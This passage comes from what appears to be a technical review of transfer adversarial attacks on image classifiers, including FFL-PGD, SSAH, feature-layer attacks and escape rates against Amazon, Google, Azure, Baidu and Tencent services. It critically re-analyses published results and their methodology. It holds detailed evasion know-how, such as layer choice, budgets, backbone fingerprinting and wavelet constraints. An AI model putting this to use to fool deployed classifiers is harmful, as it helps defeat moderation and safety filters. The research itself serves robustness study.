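The salt-and-pepper noise was lighter. It set a random 1% to 4% of the pixel values to 0 or 255. This moves a mid-grey value by about 127.5 levels, and values further from mid-grey produce a larger squared error on average, so the PSNR is at most 26 dB at 1% and 20 dB at 4%. Goodman treats anything between 20 and 40 dB as acceptable and reports that FFL-PGD stayed above 20 dB. The lightest noise also passes by that standard, although its scattered black, white and coloured dots are easy to see.

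Goodman also tested a simpler attack that blends the cat picture with a detailed background image. Its success rate was at least 98% on every service, and close to 100% when the cat made up 10% to 20% of the blend.

A high escape rate on Google, Microsoft or Clarifai is therefore weak evidence for any particular loss function, since these services also failed on images altered without one. The Amazon results are more informative because the simple transformations reached 54% and FFL-PGD reached 90%, a gap far too large to be chance. Goodman suspects that Amazon cleans up images before classifying them. But the gap shows only that a computed perturbation did better than noise, and testing the feature term requires comparing FFL-PGD with ordinary PGD.

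### FFL-PGD against PGD

Goodman reports that FFL-PGD had a higher escape rate than PGD with the same surrogate and step size. This comparison is the best evidence that the feature term helps.

At first sight the two attacks differ in another way as well. The paper introduces PGD with cross-entropy as its loss, whereas FFL-PGD uses the difference of raw scores. With a two-way surrogate this makes no difference to PGD. If $m$ is the score for "not cat" minus the score for "cat", the cross-entropy loss for a cat is $\log(1+e^m)$, and its gradient is

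$$\nabla \log(1+e^{m}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}\,\nabla m$$

The fraction is positive, so both losses have the same gradient signs and PGD takes the same steps with either, unless the lead is so large that the computer rounds the fraction to zero. If the surrogate in the test was the two-way classifier from the slides, the comparison isolates the effect of the feature term. With more than two labels, the gradients can point in different directions, and some of the gain could come from changing the class loss.

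A harder problem is that equal step sizes did not give equal perturbations. FFL-PGD had the lower PSNR throughout, so it changed the pixels more. This can happen because sign steps add up when the gradient keeps its direction and cancel when it alternates. Ten steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by 20 levels or leave it unchanged. A distance term tends to keep pushing the features in the direction they have already moved, which would plausibly make successive steps more consistent.

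Larger changes raise the escape rate for both attacks, so some of FFL-PGD's advantage may come from changing the picture more. Plotting escape rate against PSNR would show whether FFL-PGD still does better than PGD at the same PSNR, but the paper plots both measures against step size. An attacker who can tolerate a slightly worse picture might get the same benefit from PGD with a larger step.

Chance is a smaller concern, but it could still explain some of the advantage. For two attacks with escape rates near 80% and 90%, each tested on 100 separate images, a gap of 10 points is only about two standard errors. Here both attacks used the same cat images, so an image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper does not include one. The advantage appears on several services and at several step sizes, which is some reassurance, but these are repeated measurements on the same images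 and so are weaker evidence than results on new images would be.

### The ensemble attack

The other gradient-based method compared with FFL-PGD was an ensemble attack, which computes one perturbation to fool several networks at once. Goodman used AlexNet, VGG-19 and three ResNets, including ResNet-152. The escape rate stayed below 50% on Amazon, Google and Clarifai. It rose until 50 iterations and then fell.

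FFL-PGD's apparently large lead over this ensemble attack does not show that one surrogate with a feature term transfers better than five without one, because the comparison does not hold image quality constant. The ensemble perturbations were often tiny. The PSNR rose from 26.5 dB after 10 iterations to 42.5 dB after 200, which means the root-mean-square change fell from about 12 brightness levels to about 2. Goodman attributes the falling escape rate to overfitting, in which the perturbation becomes too specific to the ensemble's networks and does not survive the resizing and cropping that services apply. But a perturbation one-sixth the size would also be less likely to change a service's output, whatever it had been fitted to.

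### What happened to image quality

Although the loss has no low-level term, there is mixed evidence on whether FFL-PGD preserved low-level content better than PGD. FFL-PGD had a lower PSNR, meaning it changed pixel values more on average, but a higher SSIM, meaning it kept more of the local pattern of light and dark.

The SSIM result is the only measurement that supports the 2020 paper's description of the attack. If the result is sound, adding a deep-feature distance made the perturbation less damaging to local structure, perhaps by making it smoother or by moving it into textured areas. Goodman does not explain this effect, and no part of the objective rewards it.

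There is some reason to doubt the SSIM figures themselves. In any window, the part of SSIM that compares contrast and structure falls short of 1 by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x'-x)}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2} \;\le\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x'-x)}{C_2}$$

With the usual $C_2\approx 58.5$, this allows a check on the ensemble attack, the only one for which the paper prints both PSNR and SSIM as numbers. After 200 iterations the PSNR was 42.49 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 3.7. The average SSIM should then be at least about 0.94, except in nearly black areas, where small shifts in brightness have a large effect. The paper reports 0.77. The difference could come from averaging over very uneven images, with some almost untouched and others badly distorted, or from calculating SSIM with different constants. If the constants were different, the standard formula might change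 how FFL-PGD and PGD rank by SSIM.

Goodman's thresholds for acceptable quality are lenient. A PSNR of 20 dB allows a root-mean-square change of 25.5 levels on the 0–255 scale, about three times the largest step size in the test. Goodman counts an SSIM of 0.5 or more as good, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues needed a limit of 0.994 before they could no longer see the changes to faces. No human viewers judged the FFL-PGD images.

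### Settings missing from the paper

The most important omission is the perturbation budget, which is the size of the allowed set $S$. Goodman gives the step sizes, but he gives iteration counts for the ensemble attack and not for FFL-PGD.

So "step size 8" could describe very different attacks. With a budget of 8, the PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 dB, however many steps there are, but with a budget of 32 and ten steps it can fall to 18.0 dB. Either attack could produce images that stay above 20 dB, as FFL-PGD's reportedly did. Without the budget and the number of steps, readers cannot compare the escape rates with those of other transfer attacks, which researchers usually report at a stated budget.

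*Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's open-source toolbox for generating adversarial examples. The six attack algorithms it lists as supported include ordinary PGD but not FFL-PGD, so the toolbox does not appear to implement it.

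## SSAH: a loss that contains both halves

FFL-PGD's printed loss rewards change in deep features but has no term that protects low-level content. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Cheng Luo, Qinliang Lin and colleagues, CVPR 2022) uses a loss with a term for each. The full attack is SSAH (Semantic Similarity Attack on High-frequency components), and SSA is the version without the low-level term. Neither version uses a class loss.

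### The high-level term

SSA compares images by their embeddings, the deep features that a classifier computes just before its last layer. Its measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The attack works on a batch of images. Let $s$ be the altered image's similarity to its own original, and $u$ its similarity to whichever other original in the batch it resembles least. SSA minimises

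$$L_{\mathrm{SSA}} = \max(0,\; a s - b u), \qquad a=\max(0,\,s-m), \quad b=\max(0,\,1+m-u)$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.2. Lowering this loss pushes the image away from its original and towards the least similar image. SSA is thus a kind of feature adversary that picks its own guide and adds a push away from the starting point. It needs no labels, and the guide can change from one iteration to the next.

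In the earlier example, the photograph of a dog on a lawn has grass, ear and wheel features of (6, 2, 1). If the least similar image is the car, with features (1, 0, 5), the first push is proportional to (−0.13, −0.11, 1), so it mostly raises the wheel response. The push comes entirely from $u$, because $s$ is at its maximum of 1 at the clean image and has zero gradient there. This push towards another image lets SSA start from the original without random noise.

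Cheng Luo and colleagues call $a$ and $b$ self-paced weights because they shrink the gradient of whichever similarity is already close to its goal. They also make the attack stop sooner. If $u$ stays at 0.3, the unweighted loss $\max(0, s-u)$ reaches zero when $s$ falls to 0.3. With the weights, the loss reaches zero at about $s=0.63$, or at about $s=0.81$ with a margin of 0.4. From then on, the high-level term has no gradient, whatever label the classifier gives.

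This early stop probably explains two of the results. On ImageNet, the weights cut the ℓ2 size of SSA's perturbations from 3.12 to 2.34. On CIFAR-10, SSA fooled the classifier on 99.96% of images with the usual margin, but on only 82.02% with a margin of 0.4. SSAH's success rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed with batch size, staying between 99.89% and 99.95% for batches of 32 to 10,000 images.

### The low-level term

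The low-level term uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one band of coarse content and three bands of fine detail. SSAH rebuilds the image from the coarse band alone, which gives $\phi(x)$, and penalises

$$D(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_1$$

The transform is the Haar wavelet, the simplest one. Its low-pass filter has two equal coefficients of $\sqrt2/2$, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) sets out. Working the filter through both directions and back shows that $\phi$ replaces every 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average, separately for each colour. The penalty therefore has a simple form:

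$$D(x,x') = \sum_{\text{blocks}} \Big|\sum_{i\in\text{block}} \delta_i\Big|$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. Brightening a whole block by 8 levels costs 32. Changing its four values by +8, −8, −8 and +8 costs nothing.

The block averages that SSAH treats as "low-frequency" form a complete half-size copy of the picture, so keeping them leaves only the very finest detail to change. The blocks also make the penalty depend on position. Adding a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide incurs the same penalty as uniform brightening if the squares line up with the blocks, but no penalty if the checkerboard is shifted one pixel sideways.

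The term is meant to exploit contrast masking by confining changes to edges and busy textures. But its formula does not distinguish these from smooth areas, so it penalizes fine grain in a clear sky no more than fine grain in fur. In the example images, SSAH's perturbations still gather at edges and complex textures, while SSA's also cover some of the smooth background.

The full loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SSAH}} = L_{\mathrm{SSA}} + \lambda D, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

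### From Adam to PGD

SSAH minimises this loss with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each variable. It optimises $r=\operatorname{arctanh}(2x'-1)$ rather than the pixel value $x'$ itself, which is on a scale of 0 to 1, so that every possible $r$ gives a valid pixel value. The main white-box tests have no pixel budget, but a learning rate of 0.001 and 200 steps on ImageNet keep the changes small. The largest change to any value in an image averages 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

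The same loss would fit into PGD as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_{\mathrm{SSA}} + \lambda\nabla D\big)\Big)$$

with a minus sign because the attacker now wants a smaller loss. This version would probably work badly with $\lambda=0.1$. The gradient of $D$ at each value is the sign of its block's total change, so the low-level term contributes −0.1, 0 or +0.1. The high-level term's entries are likely to be far smaller, because a similarity that can fall by only about 1 depends on 150,528 values at once. The low-level term would then decide the step in every block whose total is not zero.

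Suppose the first step raises three values in a block by $\alpha$ and lowers the fourth by $\alpha$. The changes sum to $2\alpha$, so the second step lowers all four values, leaving total changes of $(0, 0, 0, -2\alpha)$. The third step raises all four and returns the block to its state after the first. Only blocks where the first step raises two values and lowers two avoid this cycle. The effect is weaker with Adam because its averaging cancels much of the alternation.

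A hard constraint avoids the problem. It is easier to enforce than a limit on a distance computed by a neural network, because the attacker can project onto it by subtracting each block's average from the perturbation after every step. Clipping to the pixel budget may change these averages, so the attacker has to alternate the two operations a few times. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that answer questions about images, in which PGD projects the perturbation into a chosen frequency band at each iteration. The attacks were effective in both the low and the high band.

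*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the wavelet penalty can overpower another loss. It reuses the penalty in a method that protects photographs of faces by adding perturbations that spoil the output of AI editing software. With a loss for spoiling the output and an SSIM term, the method succeeded on 100% of images. Adding the wavelet penalty cut that to 24.8%.

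Li and colleagues restored the rate to 100% by changing how they combine the gradients. When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each the part that works against the other. But the protection came back partly because the wavelet penalty became less effective. Low-frequency distortion rose from 5.3 to 42.5, compared with 88.7 without the penalty.

### White-box results on ImageNet

Cheng Luo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and compared SSAH with seven earlier attacks, three of which appear here. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are in the deep features of another network, Inception-v3, so a lower FID means the sets are closer.

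| Attack | Success | ℓ2 change | Low-frequency distortion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 54.97 | 17.41 | 45.51 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSA | 98.56% | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The low-level term lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point and removed 94% of the low-frequency distortion. SSAH's lead on that measure is expected, since its loss penalises almost the same quantity. FID and perceived colour difference are more independent checks. On colour difference, SSAH scored 124.3, between PerC-AL's 90.6 and Carlini–Wagner's 152.5.

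The two distortion columns cannot be plain Euclidean lengths, although the formula printed for low-frequency distortion gives one. On a scale of 0 to 1, PGD's budget of 8/255 per value limits the length to 12.2 for a 224-by-224 image, and the reported figure is higher. The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 figures also exceed their limit, reaching 1.91 where the maximum is 1.74. Squared lengths would fit these limits and would also agree with a later measurement in *AdvAD*, which puts PerC-AL's average length at 2.05, close to the square root of 4.35.

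If the figures are squared lengths, those of the coarse and fine bands add up to the total, so SSA's change in the fine bands was 2.34 − 1.05 = 1.29 and SSAH's was 1.75. The penalty nearly eliminated the coarse change, and the attack compensated with about a third more change in the finest detail.

Cheng Luo and colleagues also write that their attack has the lowest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In the untargeted tests this is true for ℓ∞, but on ImageNet the Carlini–Wagner attack had a smaller ℓ2 change, 1.51 against 1.81. In the targeted tests, Carlini–Wagner had the smaller ℓ2 change on all three datasets. It did so even though its confidence setting $\kappa$ was 40, and a more confident mistake takes a larger perturbation. *DASH* reports that a carefully tuned Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes outperformed newer attacks built to be hard to see, though SSAH was not in its main comparison.

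SSAH is less dependable on other kinds of network. *AdvAD* reports a re-test with the official code and default settings on 1,000 ImageNet-style images:

| Target | PGD success | SSAH success | SSAH ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 2.65 |
| Swin, a transformer | 98.5% | 96.3% | 2.41 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 99.9% | 84.6% | 2.24 |
| VisionMamba, a state-space model | 95.7% | 49.8% | 1.95 |

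Across the four networks, SSAH's perturbations are smaller where its success rate is lower. We would expect this if the high-level term often reached zero before the label changed, although the attack may also have run out of steps. AdvAD's own attack fooled each network on at least 99.7% of images with smaller perturbations than SSAH's, so SSAH is no longer the state of the art for subtle white-box attacks.

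### Transfer to other datasets and online services

Because SSAH needs only embeddings, the surrogate does not have to be trained on the classes in the pictures. Cheng Luo and colleagues tested this by attacking ImageNet photographs with small surrogates trained only on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, within a budget of 10 levels. SSAH fooled two ImageNet classifiers on 16.9% to 19.1% of images, compared with 9.2% and 10.2% for Gaussian noise.

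The features of a surrogate trained on tiny images therefore helped somewhat in attacking a much larger task, but the gain over noise was only 7 to 9 percentage points. The other baseline, GD-UAP, reached 10.2% to 14.6%, but it applies the same perturbation to every image, so it cannot adapt to individual images. The feature adversary and Dispersion Reduction also work without the target's labels and would have been stronger baselines.

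The online test used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 levels, and 200 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. AdvDrop, one of the baselines, removes fine information from an image instead of adding noise.

| Service | SSAH | Carlini–Wagner | PerC-AL | AdvDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | 18.70% | 13.82% | 15.45% | 16.26% |
| Tencent | 37.98% | 21.71% | 18.61% | 15.83% |
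| Baidu | 36.63% | 27.72% | 18.81% | 17.82% |

Rates measured over 200 images would all be multiples of 0.5%, but none of these is. All four Azure rates match a whole number of images out of 123, and all four Baidu rates match a whole number out of 101. The rates may cover only the images that each service labelled correctly before the attack. That would be good practice, but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions it.

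On those counts, SSAH fooled Azure on 23 images and AdvDrop fooled it on 20. On Baidu, SSAH beat Carlini–Wagner by 37 to 28. Chance could produce either gap. Only the lead on Tencent is clear, because a gap of 16 points is nearly three standard errors if that test used about 130 images.

The choice of baselines also favors SSAH. Carlini–Wagner and PerC-AL both try to minimize the perturbation, which tends to weaken transfer, and the test included neither PGD nor any feature attack designed to transfer. SSAH's rates are far below FFL-PGD's escape rates, but the two tests used images and settings too different for a fair comparison.

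### Whether the low-level term helps transfer

All of the transfer results are for SSAH as a whole. The supplement adds tests of targeted attacks, margins, weights, batch sizes and reduced colour depth, but no transfer test of SSA alone. We therefore can't tell whether the low-level term raised or lowered SSAH's 37.98% on Tencent. Running SSA on the same images within the same budget would answer this.

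The structure of the term is a reason to expect resizing to weaken the attack. If a service halves an image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 blocks, most of the perturbation would disappear, because SSAH keeps those averages almost unchanged. Other resizing methods would remove less, and the services do not publish which method they use.

Experiments with blurring only partly support this idea. When Li and colleagues blurred their protected faces by averaging over 5-by-5 squares, their method's success rate fell to 26.0%, while a method with nearly three times the low-frequency distortion still succeeded 57.4% of the time. They attribute the difference to the second method's low-frequency changes. But a third method, with two and a half times the low-frequency distortion of theirs, fell to 26.8%, so low-frequency content cannot fully explain the difference.

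SSAH's low FID may be a bad sign for transfer too, because it means that the altered images, as a set, barely moved in the features of Inception-v3, a network the attack had not used. In the re-test in *AdvAD*, images made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 20.4% of the time, MobileNet-V2 15.5% and VGG-19 12.7%. AdvDrop and PerC-AL did better on all three, although SSAH had beaten both on the online services. The reversal may be due to different settings, since the re-test used SSAH's defaults without the budget from the online test. PGD reached 36.0% to 41.4%, with perturbations about three times as long as SSAH's.

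Some newer transfer attacks tend to change the coarse content that SSAH protects. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations through an image generator, and its perturbations are more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any attack it is compared with. *IDATA* (2026) uses the same Haar wavelet as SSAH but changes only the low-frequency band, and reports a better balance between transfer and visibility. It applies the wavelet to the internal representation of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so its low-frequency band is not the same as a blurred picture.

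Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that low frequencies helped only against defended networks, not in transfer between undefended ones. The target's architecture may also matter. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples mislead convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies mislead transformers. If that holds for transfer attacks, SSAH's constraint should weaken the attack more against a service that runs a transformer than against one that runs a convolutional network.

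## Why changes to deep features carry over to other models, and when they do not

FFL-PGD and SSAH change the deep features of a network the attacker holds, but the target is some other network. The usual argument for expecting the change to carry over has three premises:

1. Many deployed classifiers reuse a public backbone, meaning the feature layers of a network that someone else has already trained, and add their own output layer.
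2. Networks built this way compute similar features for the same image.
3. Damage to those features therefore spreads to any output that depends on them.

Goodman relies on this argument when he assumes that the main cloud services build on the same public networks as his surrogate. The argument is well supported for a classifier that copied the surrogate's layers and kept them unchanged, but the evidence is more mixed for other targets.

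### Classifiers built on a public teacher

Wang, Yao and colleagues call the public network the teacher and the classifier built on it the student. The student's owner copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new output layer, and decides how many of the copied layers to freeze during training.

The attacker in this study has access to the teacher but not the student's weights or training data. To get a particular wrong label, they alter the image, within a DSSIM limit, so that its features at one of the teacher's layers resemble those of a photograph from that class. For an untargeted attack, they try photographs from five classes and keep the closest match. In both cases, they don't query the student before submitting the finished image.

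| Student's task | Teacher | Frozen layers | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Attacks succeed less often as the owner retrains more layers, but the student models also differ in task, DSSIM limit and, in part, architecture. The 100% success rate for irises means little, because that student was so sensitive to noise that untargeted attacks almost always worked at any layer.

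Two other results strengthen the case. On the traffic-sign student, the attack worked best at layer 10, the deepest frozen layer, and less well at layers on either side. Wang, Yao and colleagues also built another flower classifier with the same 102 classes but a frozen VGG16 backbone. Under the same DSSIM limit, the attack on it succeeded 99.4% of the time.

What matters seems to be how far the weights have moved, and an owner can unfreeze every layer without moving them much. A student that followed the PyTorch software library's tutorial fell to 88.0% of attacks with frozen layers and to 87.4% with every layer retrained. The retraining had lasted only 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate. (This student told ants from bees, and with two classes any wrong label is the chosen one, so the task was easier for the attacker.)

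Fewer than 0.3% of images made by running the Carlini–Wagner attack on a teacher's output scores changed a student's label. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to the student's new output layer, which has different decision boundaries. The attack also minimizes the perturbation, so its images may have only barely crossed the teacher's boundary. FFL-PGD avoids part of the problem by training its surrogate's last layer on the service's own labels.

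### How common such classifiers are

The 2018 study describes what software companies recommended to their customers. Google's tutorial froze everything except the last layer of Inception-v3 by default, while Microsoft's default was to retrain the whole network. PyTorch's tutorial offered both methods but reported higher accuracy with frozen layers. These instructions are for building a small classifier and don't show how Google or Microsoft built the general image services that Goodman attacked.

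A large company also has less reason to freeze layers. Freezing more layers can help when data is scarce. With 50 training images per face, a student model had 19.1% accuracy when only its first 13 layers were frozen and 97.69% when 15 were. But the flower task had more images and was further from the teacher's task, and there ResNet50 had 43.63% accuracy with all but its last layer frozen and 95.59% when fully retrained. A service with thousands of labels and plenty of photographs is more like the flower task, if it uses a public backbone at all.

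An attacker can sometimes check which teacher a student was built on. Wang, Yao and colleagues made an image for which a candidate teacher's last features are all close to zero. If the student uses those features unchanged, its scores contain only the output layer's constant offsets, which are unusually even across classes. They measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. Across seven students built on seven different teachers, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The check needs scores for all the classes, though, and a commercial service may return only a few labels.

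### Which layer to attack

If the target model reuses all the surrogate's feature layers and keeps them frozen, the best layer to attack is the last of these, because only the output layer comes after it. FFL-PGD attacks the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, which is a sensible choice against a service that uses a frozen ResNet-152.

Attacking an earlier layer usually works better when the target has a different backbone. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann compared pictures of what individual filters respond to in several convolutional networks. Filters near the output depended on the network and its task, and attacks on the last layers worked on the surrogate but transferred poorly. Filters in the middle layers responded to textures and similar patterns, and looked much alike across networks. The early edge and colour filters are also similar across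 networks, but they found that disturbing these filters took larger perturbations.

They tested this by training a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any image in one pass, to maximise the squared feature distance at a single layer. They tried about five layers per surrogate and kept the best. For ResNet-152, which FFL-PGD uses, the best layer was the output of the third of its four stages. With a budget of 10 levels, that generator fooled four other networks on an average of 90.5% of images. Generators trained with two class-based losses reached 84.9% and 81.3%.

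"Middle" is a loose word here, since ResNet-152's third stage ends only three blocks before the final feature map. Those three blocks may still matter. Goodman reports FFL-PGD results only for the last convolutional layer, but it would be easy to test the attack at an earlier one. An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone would probably do better to use a slightly earlier layer, because the attack loses little effectiveness even when the target has frozen everything. On the face student, attacks at layer 13 worked nearly as well as attacks at layer 15.

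The best layer depends on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, according to both Nakka and Salzmann and Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*. An attacker can therefore choose it at home, by treating a second public network as a practice target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues chose layers of a ResNet-50 surrogate with DenseNet-121 as the practice target, then used the same layers against VGG-16:

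| What the attack changes | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores only | 48.7% | 1.5% |
| One intermediate layer | 86.6% | 13.6% |
| One intermediate layer and output scores | 80.9% | 24.9% |
| Five intermediate layers | 92.7% | 31.0% |
| Five intermediate layers and output scores | 88.8% | 43.5% |

All these attacks aimed at a chosen label, with a budget of 16. Adding the class loss made them better at reaching that label but slightly worse at causing mistakes in general. FFL-PGD is designed to cause any mistake and also combines a class loss with a feature term, so the class loss might make it less effective. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because FFL-PGD's class loss pushes away from the correct label instead of towards a chosen one.

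### Feature losses compared from one surrogate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation budget of 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The surrogate for the losses below was a ResNet-50. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

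| Loss | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 32.1% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% |

RPA is a variant of FIA that blanks out patches of various sizes when it estimates which features matter. BFA estimates this from the intermediate images of an ordinary attack.

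The two oldest feature losses, the Intermediate Level Attack and FIA, beat the class loss by 11 to 13 points on VGG-16 but did no better on ViT. With 1,000 images, a gap of two points could easily be chance. FIA did far better in its developers' own tests, which used other surrogates. The newer losses beat the class loss on every target, so a convolutional surrogate's features have something in common with a transformer's, but an attack has to target the right ones. ViT was still the hardest of the four models to fool.

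Attacks without a feature loss can also transfer this well. OPS, which keeps the class loss but averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%. The benchmark gives every attack the same number of steps but not the same amount of computation, and OPS computes many gradients per step. Even so, its large lead on ViT counts against the idea that transfer depends on putting deep features in the objective.

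### Similar features means similar angles

Two networks can compute "similar features" even when no individual value in one matches a value in the other. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network often has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that are not all at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that evidence for one concept also changes how strongly the network registers others.

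Suppose a small network stores cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and ship as (−0.6, 0.8). An attacker wants to turn "cat" into "dog". In the linear networks of the study, the best change to the evidence for class $i$ is proportional to

$$v_i^\top (v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{cat}})$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for that class. For ship this is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the attacker adds some evidence of a ship. If a second network stores ship as (0.8, −0.6), the result is −1.4, and the same added evidence makes "cat" more secure. Rotating all three directions together changes nothing, because the formula depends only on their lengths and the angles between them.

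Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on a task in which each class had its own inputs and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. The networks had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, which forced them into superposition. How well attacks transferred between networks with different random starts depended on which inputs tended to be active together:

- When all inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes in different ways and 5% of attacks transferred.
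- When classes came in pairs that were active together, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

This fits the second premise, since networks trained on similar photographs meet similar correlations. But Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer rates only on the toy networks. They also trained vision transformers on small photographs and found similar class arrangements across random starts. This should favour transfer, but their tests on the transformers examined the structure of attacks on each network. Transfer rates from ResNet-50 to ViT are low, so training on similar photographs does not guarantee transfer between different designs.

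### Perturbing activations instead of images

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, report that attacks in "representation space" do not transfer unless the two models' representations line up. At first sight this contradicts every result above. The difference is in where the attacker adds the perturbation. If $\phi(x)$ is a network's hidden representation of an image and $w$ its output weights, the two kinds of attack produce

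$$w^\top \phi(x+\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^\top\big(\phi(x)+\delta\big)$$

$\delta$ is a change to the pixels in the left-hand expression and a list of numbers added directly to the hidden activations in the right-hand one. There may be no image that produces the resulting activations.

Gupta and colleagues consider a second network that gives exactly the same outputs as the first but stores its features in rotated form. A changed image affects both networks equally, but the same change to their activations affects them differently, because the same list of numbers represents an unrelated direction in the second network. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its size on the first. With the 2,048 averaged features of ResNet-152, that is under 2%, and the effect is as likely to help the correct class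 as to harm it.

In an experiment with ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random initialization, perturbations of the images transferred with little or no loss, while perturbations of the activations mostly failed on the other networks. Activation perturbations at the earliest layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

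FFL-PGD, SSAH and the other attacks on deep features are cases of the left-hand expression. They use the surrogate's features to choose a change to the pixels, and the target then computes its own features from the altered image. The finding is therefore not evidence against them.

Agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer from one network to another. The proof of transfer assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, including altered ones. Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks all learned the same task with over 95% accuracy, but in one condition only 5% of attacks on their inputs transferred.

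### From damaged features to wrong outputs

A change in the features affects a model's output only to the extent that the output layer's weights respond to it. A cat-or-not classifier built on 2,048 features responds to a single direction in that feature space, so a large change in a random direction would barely move its score. This is a weakness of the third premise, and it matters most for attacks that reward distance alone. Copying the features of a photograph from another class avoids the problem, because an output layer must give identical features the same label. FFL-PGD's class loss also helps, because it steers the change in a direction that at least the surrogate's output layer responds to.

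The damage often spreads to models with quite different outputs. Nakka and Salzmann tested their generators on four object detectors with a budget of 16. The feature-based generator, trained against ResNet-152 on ImageNet photographs, cut the detectors' mean average precision from 62.7 to 6.5, and the two class-based generators cut it to 11.6 and 13.5. When the surrogate was Inception-v3, one class-based generator cut it to 13.0, compared with 14.5 for the feature-based one. A perturbation can thus ruin features that other tasks need even if its loss doesn't explicitly target them.

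Adversarial images can sometimes transfer between models that share no deep features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images on a VGG16 network and tested them on classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed count of the edge directions in each part of a picture. These classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. However, their accuracy was already low, at 23% to 41% in cross-validation, and the adversarial images seem to have been altered copies of their training images, so some of the loss may come from the classifiers no longer recognising images they had memorised.

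Single-step FGSM did more harm than PGD in every case to the classical classifiers in the test, such as nearest neighbours and decision trees. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the edge counts discard. If so, part of the transferred effect is damage to edges, the low-level content that attacks in this family are meant to preserve.

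## Other tests on commercial image classifiers

A commercial service returns several labels, each with a confidence score, so researchers testing an attack on it must decide which answers count as mistakes, and studies have used different criteria.

### What counts as a success

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, show what AWS Rekognition, Amazon's image service, returned for an unaltered photograph of a baseball. The labels were "Sports" at 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Suppose an attack lowers "Sports" to 80% and "Baseball" to 60% and leaves "Sphere" where it was. Whether the attack has worked depends on the rule:

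- If the top label has to be "baseball", the service was already wrong before the attack.
- If success means that the top label changed, the attack worked, because "Sphere" is now first.
- If success means that no acceptable label is left, the attack failed, because the service still returns "Baseball".
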